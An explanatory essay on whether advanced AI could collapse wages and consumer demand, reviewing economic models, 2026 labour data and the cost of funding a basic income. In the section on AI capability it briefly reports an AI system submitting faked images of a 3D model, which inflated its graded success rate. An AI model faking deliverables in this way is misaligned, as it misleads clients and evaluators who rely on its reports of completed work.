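Workers with a tiny share of income needn't be destitute. Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before automation. Suppose a small group of workers could move to a zone without AI and work the old way. If they could produce more there than they earned in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But in a competitive market, nobody can raise output by rearranging workers, so their wages must be at least as high as what they could produce without AI.

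This guarantee covers workers as a group, so some of them could still lose. Restrepo's proof also starts from an economy with no compute, whereas today's economy is partly automated. Thompson and colleagues therefore consider it much less certain that workers would end up better off than they are now.

A small example shows why. A hundred workers make furniture, and their output is the square root of the product of design work and building work. Each worker can do one unit of either. There are also 900 units of compute, which are useless until engineers learn to automate a task. They learn to automate design first, and one unit of compute then does one unit of design. Once they can automate building too, each unit of building work takes four units of compute.

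| | No automation | AI can design | AI can design and build |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Design work** | 50 | 900 | 650 |
| **Building work** | 50 | 100 | 162.5 |
| **Output** | 50 | 300 | 325 |
| **Total wages** | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| **Labour share** | 100% | 50% | 31% |

Wages end up twice as high as they were without automation, so Restrepo's guarantee holds. But they are a third lower than when AI could only design. Each builder was very valuable then, because builders were scarce and had an enormous supply of designs to work from. They lost this advantage as soon as compute could build too.

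Whether average wages end up higher than today depends on what is limiting automation. Restrepo shows that if engineers know how to automate the work but don't have enough compute, total wages rise throughout the transition and average wages end up higher. When compute is available but engineers don't yet know how to automate the work, a breakthrough can suddenly replace a whole kind of work, and total wages can rise or fall sharply.

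Even well-paid workers would lose most of their economic leverage. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working. In his AGI economy, machines could keep expanding all the bottleneck work without us, so a general strike would cost firms comparatively little.

### When wages collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines take over tasks, starting with those that require the least computing. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that still need people, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Investment in new machines helps workers by giving each of them more to work with.

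Workers earn more than the machines that could replace them as long as the automated share of tasks stays below *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of work machines can do and *L* the amount people can do. If machines can do ten times as much as people, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In an example with these numbers, wages climb steeply until machines can do just over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the threshold.

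Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise about as fast as output, which grows by 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | All of them | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | All of them | They collapse after about 3 years |
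| Burst of automation | Many at once, but some always remain | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh's equations imply that wages in both AGI scenarios end up about 64% below where they started and stay there while output grows by 18% a year. This is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, which allows workers to lose the gains they made from partial automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation takes away all of those gains, so workers earn exactly what they would with no automation.

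Wages also depend on the speed of automation. If some human tasks always remain, wages in the model grow fastest when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse. Slower automation could therefore benefit workers, although the economy would produce less.

Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is based on the scenario in which AGI takes 20 years to arrive. Wages collapse in that scenario because it assumes that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines eventually reach. The assumption is reasonable, since human brains have finite capacity and AGI can by definition do nearly all human work. But Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that people might reserve for humans, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs,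 wages could keep growing even after machines became able to do everything. Wages may therefore depend as much on how much work people refuse to automate as on what AI can do.

### Competing with AI for land and energy

Restrepo's guarantee also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. But a zone without AI would need land and energy, which AI companies might want too.

Suppose a farmer rents a plot for $40 a day and grows $100 of food a day on it, so he keeps $60. If an AI company offers $95 a day to put solar panels on the plot, the farmer has to match the offer or leave. If he matches it, he is as productive as before but earns only $5 a day. Higher food prices might save his income, but they would hurt everyone else who buys food out of their wages.

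Korinek and Suh find that wages can eventually fall even in their optimistic business-as-usual scenario if a resource such as minerals is in fixed supply. When they repeat the simulation with such a resource receiving 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and workers have lost their advantage over machines by year 25. The fixed resource limits how many machines are worth building, so automation eventually outpaces investment.

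Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and people own those resources too. The second point is true of people as a group, but the farmer in the example doesn't own his plot, so the $55 a day he loses goes to his landlord. People who own nothing but their ability to work could see their wages collapse even though society as a whole gets richer.

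### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists object that people would always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Suppose that in one hour an AI server can write 100 reports or plan 10 school lessons, while a teacher can write one report or plan one lesson. The server is better at both, but it could write 10 reports in the time it takes to plan a lesson, while the teacher could write only one. If the teacher plans a lesson and exchanges it for five reports, both sides do better than they would alone.

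The principle does show that people still have something to offer once AI is better at everything. As long as compute is limited, its owners can gain by leaving some work to people and using the compute elsewhere.

It doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. If renting the server costs $5 an hour and a lesson plan from it costs 50 cents, the teacher can't charge more than 50 cents for an hour's work. If the rent falls to 50 cents, the most she can charge is 5 cents. The trade still benefits both sides at that price, but she can't afford food on it. Employing people also has costs. A worker who needs supervision, or whose mistakes hold up a fast automated process, may not be worth hiring even if they work for free.

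AI might not leave whole occupations to people either. Restrepo notes that when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price. With abundant compute, AI would be in the large country's position, so it would write the reports and plan lessons too.

### What AI can do in late 2026

We can't tell from current wages which model is right. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers keep doing better until machines can do four fifths of tasks, so a healthy job market doesn't rule out a later collapse. Tests of AI on real work are better evidence of how close that point might be.

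The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

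Cost matters as well as ability. The projects were worth about $600 each on average, and the July leader could spend up to $150 on each attempt. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $930, more than hiring the freelancer. With the same budget and a 41.3% success rate, the cost would be about $360. A client would still have to pay someone to find the failures, because AI can't do this reliably. In July, automated graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. GPT-5.5 once submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model.

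METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. But these are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and most employers would want a worker who succeeds more than half the time.

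Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. The two best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A second test in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, included newer models, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI can therefore do a large part of many office jobs, but a person usually still needs to complete or check the work.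 This is closer to the middle column of the furniture example than to the last, though that may soon change if AI keeps improving at its current rate.

### Jobs, hiring and pay

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The best evidence on young workers comes from the payroll records of ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses these records to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few.

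They have since extended the data to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026). Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

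The pattern of these declines is consistent with AI causing them. They are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Employment of young workers has declined in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment of experienced workers has grown in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies or account for higher interest rates.

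Even so, they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Official survey data are less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026, when a new class was entering the job market, than in earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment figures leave out graduates who want a job but have stopped looking. Counting them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

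Both sets of findings may be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a teacher instead, employment in programming falls but unemployment doesn't rise. Other research hasn't settled the matter. Fairlie and Wu list four recent studies that found sizeable declines in exposed occupations and four that found limited effects or other explanations.

The pattern in France is similar to the one in the American payroll data. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at companies that use AI heavily doesn't differ significantly from that at other companies.

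There is less evidence that AI has affected wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that companies have adjusted mainly by changing how many young people they employ, not by changing base pay. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, instead suggests that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs, according to Lichtenberg's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026). The slow recent growth of US hourly pay fits his theory but could have other causes. So far, wages have not collapsed as they do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

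### The reasons employers give

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October. That brought the year's total attributed to AI to 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The total is up 160% on the same period of 2025, but it amounts to fewer than one in a thousand American workers.

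Employers announced 692,510 job cuts for all reasons in the first 11 months of the year, 41% fewer than a year earlier, and their hiring plans rose (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.1% in October (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). If AI were already destroying jobs on a large scale, these figures should be worse.

Employers also have reasons to exaggerate the role of AI. Investors may prefer hearing that a company is automating to hearing that it hired too many people or is losing customers. Fairlie and Wu report that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with his own interest in defending AI, calls it a convenient scapegoat. He says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. That explanation is becoming less convincing as models improve. In November, many of the companies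 that cited AI as a reason for job cuts were insurers and makers of consumer goods rather than technology firms, and they linked the cuts to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, only about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, while about 9% credited it with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But neither workers' recollections nor announced layoffs can capture the clearest change in the payroll data, because a company that stops hiring graduates doesn't have to lay anyone off, and the graduates may never learn that the jobs would have existed.

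## Would companies still need people as customers?

A common objection to this scenario is that companies can't impoverish their customers without losing sales. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, an essay on a personal website, recalls the union leader Walter Reuther's quip to Henry Ford that robots do not buy cars. *Who’s Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, asks where demand for AI will come from when most people can't afford it.

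The objection makes two claims: mass poverty would hurt companies, and companies would therefore prevent it. The first could be true without the second.

### A saving for one firm and a loss for all

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, explain why companies might destroy their own market even if all of them saw it coming. In their model, *N* identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for one of the firms. Each firm chooses *α*, the fraction of its jobs to automate. Automating a job saves the firm *s*, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI, *c*. It also reduces sales, because the person who held the job has less to spend. Suppose workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of their pay through new work or benefits. Each automated job then reduces the firms' total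 sales by

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

The firms share this loss equally, so the one that automated the job bears only *ℓ*/*N*.

Firms automate the easiest jobs first, and adopting AI costs more for each further job. The model represents this with an extra cost of *kα* for the next job. A firm stops when automating one more job would add nothing to its profit:

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *kα* = 0, which gives *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

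If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

*s* − *ℓ* − *kα* = 0, which gives *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

The competitive rate is higher by *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. Each firm does best by automating at this rate whatever its rivals do, because their choices don't appear in its calculation. Neither foresight nor an unenforceable promise of restraint lowers the rate.

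In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and people who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. If the wage is $100, automating a job saves $70. The worker loses $70 of income, so the firms lose $35 of sales. When there are very many firms, each bears almost none of that loss and automates 70/*k* of its jobs. Automating half as many, 35/*k*, would be best for the firms as a group.

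With *k* set at $100, the equations give these results:

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Fall in workers' income | Profit gained per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 24.5% | $6.13 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 36.8% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | 45.5% | $1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | 49% | $0 |

In the last row, automation halves workers' income and leaves the firms no richer than before. A monopolist does much better because it bears the whole loss of sales and so automates fewer jobs. But even the monopolist automates a third of its jobs, and its workers lose about a quarter of their income. The need for customers makes layoffs less profitable, but firms still gain from some of them.

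The firms also wouldn't gain by giving people money to spend. If one of seven firms shared $100 of its profit with its workers, they would spend $50 on the seven firms' products, and about $7 would come back to the firm that paid. If all seven shared their profits, they would get back only half of what they gave away, and they would in effect be giving away the products people bought with it.

### Why a tax changes the incentive and a basic income doesn't

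People receive a basic income whether or not they have a job, so it raises each firm's sales by the same amount however many jobs the firm automates. With seven firms, automating one more job still saves a firm $70 and loses it $5 in sales, so all seven still automate 65% of their jobs. People can buy more and firms earn more, but the payment doesn't slow the layoffs. If higher profits attract new firms, automation speeds up a little, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

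Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs work differently, because they reduce the sales lost with each job. If benefits and new work replaced 65% of lost pay instead of 30%, the seven firms would automate slightly more of their jobs (67.5%). But the automation rate that is best for the firms as a group would rise from 35% to 52.5%, so far less of the automation would be wasteful.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals:

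*τ* = *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)

With seven firms, the tax is $30, which is the $35 of lost sales minus the $5 the firm already bears. A firm that saves $70 then subtracts $30 in tax and $5 in lost sales, and stops automating at 35% of jobs. A tax on profits wouldn't have this effect, because if automating 65% of jobs gives a firm its highest profit, it also leaves the firm the most after, say, a 20% tax. The automation tax is meant to change what firms do, unlike taxes meant to fund a basic income, although its revenue could pay for retraining. If retraining helped people earn more after losing their jobs, *ℓ* would fall and the tax could fall with it.

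The tax would be hard to collect. The government would have to know how many jobs each firm had automated, and a new company that used AI from the start would have no former employees to count. Firms might also move the work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or charges at the border, like those some countries use for carbon. The tax is meant only to bring automation to the level that is best for profits, at which workers still lose a quarter of their income. A government that cared about workers for their own sake would set the tax higher.

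The March 2026 version of the paper concludes that "only" such a tax can correct the problem. A later abstract, quoted in *marx keynes and ai* from the left-wing newsletter Unpopular Front, drops the word "only" and describes the model as one of "a transitioning economy". Both changes are improvements, since the paper compared only six policies and people might eventually find new work. Unpopular Front accepts the diagnosis but calls the tax "kind of milquetoast". It argues that if competition forces firms into investments that harm all of them, society should coordinate investment instead of charging firms for their mistakes.

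### Where the money goes

The numbers in the illustration are not estimates, and the result depends heavily on what happens to the money that firms stop paying in wages. In the basic model, none of it returns to the firms as sales, because neither the owners nor the people who supply the AI or help to install it spend any of what they earn from it on the firms' products.

The economist Brian Albrecht criticises this kind of reasoning in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026). He is responding to a widely read essay, cited in *The AI Layoff Trap*, that imagined AI causing an economic crisis by 2028. He points out that every dollar of output is someone's income. If a data centre replaces 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the revenue and either spend it or save it. Their savings can pay for investment, which is also spending. Customers who pay less for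 services because AI provides them also have more money for other things.

This objection concerns a central assumption of the model. The trap exists only if workers spend more of each dollar in this market than owners and AI suppliers do. If everyone who received the firms' money spent half of it on the firms' products, as workers do, automation would not reduce sales at all, and there would be no trap.

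Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend their profits, and find that this reduces automation only slightly. If owners spent half their profits on the firms' products, seven firms would automate about 61% of jobs instead of 65%. The effect is small because adoption costs use up most of the saving on the last jobs a firm automates, so its owners have little extra to spend. But the engineers and chipmakers who are paid those adoption costs also buy things, and their spending is left out of the calculation.

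The paper's other extensions mostly support its conclusion. If AI produces more than the workers it replaces, firms automate faster to take customers from one another, but these gains cancel out when all of them do it. If layoffs push wages down, replacing people saves less, so firms automate fewer jobs, but the people who keep their jobs earn less. The paper also argues that modelling a single industry understates the danger, because a laid-off carworker spends less at restaurants as well. But money leaving one industry can also go to another, as when a car company's owner pays builders for a second home.

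Income equals output even in a recession, when factories are underused, so Albrecht's accounting can't guarantee that people will buy everything the economy could produce. He accepts that downward spirals happen, but thinks falling prices usually stop them and that anyone predicting one needs to explain why falling prices wouldn't stop it.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, lets prices, wages and savings adjust, but the results still vary widely depending on what AI does. In one of the paper's two scenarios, which are not forecasts, AI displaces a great deal of low-skilled work and makes existing equipment obsolete, and total consumption ends up 51% lower than without automation. In the other, AI raises productivity more and does less of this damage, and consumption ends up 18% higher.

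In the better scenario, total consumption rises by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume about 17% less. Companies as a whole would have no shortage of customers, even though their poorest customers would be worse off. Bayraktar also estimates that when AI raises the value of people's shares by a dollar, they spend only about 1.6 cents more, because most shares belong to people who hardly change their spending when they get richer. Rising share prices are therefore a poor substitute for wages as a source of consumer spending.

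So far, there is little sign of the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability rather than a crisis already under way. They say the evidence would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors. In 2026, American consumer spending has kept growing, and employers have announced fewer job cuts than in 2025.

### When a whole town automates

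A local economy can lose its customers even if the world as a whole doesn't. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region of service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists to work with the AI or let the AI replace part of the team. A full team does better work and earns more from each sale, but the firm has to pay the specialists even when business is slow. AI fees rise and fall with sales and go to a supplier outside the region.

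Here is an example with invented numbers that fit their equations. A full team costs $100,000 a year, and AI can replace 55% of it. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a full team and 50 cents if it doesn't. Clients elsewhere spend $150,000 a year at each firm, local workers spend half their wages on local services, and the firms' owners live elsewhere.

| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
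|---|---|---|
| **Sales per firm** | $200,000 | $172,500 |
| **Profit with a full team** | $60,000 | $38,000 |
| **Profit with automation** | $55,000 | $41,250 |

In Banerjee and Wang's town, a firm earns more by doing what the other firms do, whether that is keeping their teams or automating. Either situation can last, but every firm is $18,750 a year better off when they all keep their teams. If automated firms paid a little to those that rebuilt their teams, the town could return to that situation, and the payments could then stop. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do, so the tax has to stay for as long as the problem does.

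Local ownership of the firms would keep profits in the town, but Banerjee and Wang find that it can make the trap possible under a wider range of conditions, because AI fees leave the town whoever owns the firms. The fees become income wherever the AI supplier and its investors live. The town's loss of customers gives the supplier no strong reason to help, because the region is only a small part of the supplier's market.

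### Could owners sell to one another?

Suppose AI took over all work everywhere. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers have no income, so only the owners can pay for anything, and they want just 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000, so most of the machines stand idle.

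Imas then gives a numerical example of a larger economy, in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they earn and owners spend 20 cents. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 5%, output would fall by nearly half, even after allowing for cheaper goods. But this example assumes that nobody invests the owners' savings. Investment could fill the gap if it rose from 15% of output to more than half. Imas doubts that it could rise so far without many new opportunities. He still thinks AI probably wouldn't shrink the economy, because rich people keep finding new things to want, such as longer lives, and governments would probably step in before output fell.

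Even if he is wrong about that, the island example doesn't support the objection well. The island's economy shrinks, but the owners still get all the fish and coconuts they want. They lose only their sales to workers, whose only money was the wages the owners paid them. The collapse is a disaster for the workers, but the owners have no selfish reason to prevent it.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a post from about 2023, makes the same point about AGI. The title comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. In the post's scenario, some 10,000 people control AGI and robots that can do any job. They could trade with one another and "leave everyone else to fend for themselves". One owner's machines might build power stations in exchange for medicines from another's. If these people paid for a basic income, everyone else would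 be relying on their benevolence.

Ten thousand people couldn't replace today's shoppers by buying luxuries for themselves. To match current American consumer spending of $22.3 trillion, each would have to spend about $2.2 billion a year. But they could spend that much on data centres, spacecraft, research into ageing or private armies, and governments could buy weapons and infrastructure. AI companies already buy enormous amounts of compute from other companies. Most investors in compute today presumably expect it to serve paying customers eventually, many of them businesses that sell to the public. But an owner who wanted compute for its own sake, or a state that wanted it for military power, wouldn't need those customers.

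This also answers Scott Alexander's doubt that anyone would finance a closed loop of steel and mining robots, since someone who wanted the robots to build a fleet of spacecraft would do so. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* argues that an economy doesn't in principle need human consumers, though it notes that growth driven by investment and government spending has eventually run out in the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Those countries are an uncertain guide, because none of them had machines that could do all the work.

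An economy could make food and clothes for everyone at very little cost and still leave many people without them. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which production becomes extremely cheap but land, energy and specialised compute stay scarce. People's access to goods then depends on how much they can spend and which assets they own.

The people left out might still trade among themselves. One commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* argued that the owners would have to control all the natural resources too, or the rest of the world could build its own AGI later. He therefore saw the scenario as a violent takeover, not a peaceful withdrawal. He also rejected the comparison with the butcher, because states collect taxes by force and voters keep their formal power even if nobody needs their work. The author replied that these institutions might survive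 for a while out of inertia, but wouldn't be stable once the powerful had nothing to fear from ignoring them. If the commenter is right, people's votes would protect them much more than their role as customers.

The objection that companies need customers is strongest during the transition, when companies still own car plants, supermarkets and brands that are worth little unless millions of people have money to spend. These companies would have good reason to lobby for a basic income, as long as someone else paid for it. A carmaker, for example, might support one funded by a tax on AI companies. That reason would weaken as investors moved their money into businesses that sell to owners and governments.

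A basic income would also keep people in the market as customers. Firms would compete for their money, so people could still influence what firms made by buying good products and abandoning bad ones. But as customers, they would have no say in how much income they received.

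## Who would pay for a basic income, and what would it provide?

The size of a basic income would depend on who paid for it and how much they could raise. A useful benchmark for the United States is $1,000 a month, the amount paid in the largest American cash trial. That is $12,000 a year, about three quarters of the official poverty line for someone living alone.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

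Matthews (2026), in *Donald Trump dangles $5,000 checks in last speech before midterms*, cites a Census Bureau estimate of 245.3 million adult citizens. Giving each of them $12,000 a year would cost $2.94 trillion annually, and children and noncitizen residents would receive nothing.

Consumers spend $22.3 trillion a year, a little over two thirds of GDP, so GDP is roughly $33 trillion. The payment would take about 9% of that. Federal revenue was $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal year 2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Eleven months of payments would have used 56% of that revenue, when the government was already spending $2.0 trillion more than it took in.

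AI developers couldn't come close to paying for the basic income out of their current revenue. It would cost about $8 billion a day, so Anthropic's entire revenue for the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion, would cover two days. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also have no profits to tax, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026).

The companies that sell AI infrastructure and distribute AI products are much richer. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, by Ramzanali's count, but ending all of them would fund the payment for only nine days. Across the economy, the Bureau of Economic Analysis recorded a rise of $400.9 billion in annual corporate profits in the second quarter of 2026. Even a 100% tax on that increase would cover only about 14% of the payment.

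These comparisons use the gross cost, which counts money that people would pay in tax and then get straight back. Suppose five adults earn $300,000 between them, and a flat 20% tax pays for everyone's $12,000:

| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | +$2,000 |
| $80,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 | −$4,000 |
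| $150,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | −$18,000 |

The gross cost is $60,000, but the net cost, which is the amount that moves from one person to another, is only $22,000, or 37% of the gross. At the same ratio, the net cost for the whole country would be about $1.1 trillion, or 3.3% of GDP.

The philosopher Karl Widerquist found a lower ratio of net to gross cost in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017). He estimated that paying $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child, with a 50% tax on other income, would have a net cost of $539 billion, about a sixth of the gross. At that ratio, the net cost of today's $2.94 trillion would be about $0.5 trillion. The net cost is low because the tax is steep. A single person earning more than $24,000 would pay more in tax than they received, and low-paid workers would keep only half of each extra dollar.

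A government could also save money by replacing existing benefits. Social Security already pays most retired people more than $1,000 a month, so the government could leave them out of the basic income, but then they would gain nothing from it.

### If output rises and wages shrink

The net cost is low only if most adults have earnings and pay some of the money back in tax. Suppose that in the five-person example, AI takes over all the work and one person owns the AI, receiving the whole $300,000 while the others earn nothing. The tax rate is still 20% and the payment is still $12,000, but the net transfer rises from $22,000 to $48,000, all of it from the owner to the other four.

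Higher output would make a basic income easier to fund. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output grows by 18% a year. After ten years at that rate, the American economy would be about five times its present size, and a $12,000 payment would cost 1.7% of GDP instead of 9%. But the payment would fall further behind average output per person each year, as the average rose roughly fivefold over the decade. If the payment grew with the economy, it would still cost 9% of GDP.

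The government would also have to replace the taxes that workers no longer paid. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali, which is around $3.9 trillion a year at the 2026 pace. If wages disappeared, filling that hole would cost more than the basic income itself. This is how much new revenue the government would need to do both, as a share of GDP:

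| | GDP as it is now | GDP doubled |
|---|---|---|
| **Wage taxes unchanged** | 9% | 4.5% |
| **Wage taxes halved** | 15% | 7% |
| **Wage taxes gone** | 21% | 10% |

The table holds all other revenue constant in dollars. In practice, taxes on profits and capital gains would bring in more as the owners of AI got richer, though Ramzanali notes that current law taxes capital more lightly than labour. The table also leaves out the existing deficit, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to reach $2.1 trillion for the full fiscal year, according to CRFB's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026*.

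Raising tax rates on the remaining workers wouldn't solve the problem. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise:

maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* reflects how far taxable work shrinks when the government taxes it. If *ε* is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum is 40% of GDP when labour and capital each get half. It falls to 9.5% when labour gets a tenth, which would barely cover the basic income at today's GDP and leave nothing for schools, courts or defence. When labour gets a hundredth, the maximum is 1%.

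### Taxing AI companies and their investors

In June 2026, Dario Amodei suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a basic income could be paid for with taxes on "relevant companies", which would include his own, or with a higher capital gains tax. He doesn't give an amount or a tax rate. He would first take several other steps, such as collecting better data on job losses, rewarding employers who keep their staff, and offering wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job.

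Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes responses to unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and "unprecedented" levels, and includes basic income only at the last. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, far below that. A trigger based on unemployment could also miss a collapse in pay, since people might keep working for much less. For this reason, Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income.

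Both of Amodei's taxes could bring in money long after people have lost the wages it is meant to replace. A company that reinvests everything it earns may report no taxable profit for years while becoming enormously valuable. A capital gains tax would eventually apply to that increase in value, but under current US law an investor generally owes nothing until selling the shares. A founder who never sells can borrow against the shares instead. The government could avoid the delay by taxing gains each year or taking payment in shares.

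### A tax on tokens

A token tax would raise money even before AI companies make a profit. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that charge. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax rate is 10%, the AI company would owe the government 10 cents.

The company would have a motive to underreport its tokens, so under the proposal, the cloud providers whose computers run the models would check its reports. A provider would first compare the reported tokens with its own logs. If it couldn't verify the count, it would charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's internal workings. Only this intrusive last step would work today,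 because nobody has solved the technical problems with the other two. For example, a model may generate hidden reasoning that an auditor can't see, and a company can count the same text as different numbers of tokens.

A company that runs an open model on its own computers would bypass the cloud provider. To detect such companies, governments might need to keep an international register of advanced chips, which Irwin and colleagues list as a subject for research.

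They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation. If engineers halve the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, a computation tax brings in half as much, even though the text replaces just as much human work. But their token tax is a percentage of the price, so if the developer passed on the savings by halving its price, revenue from that tax would also fall by half.

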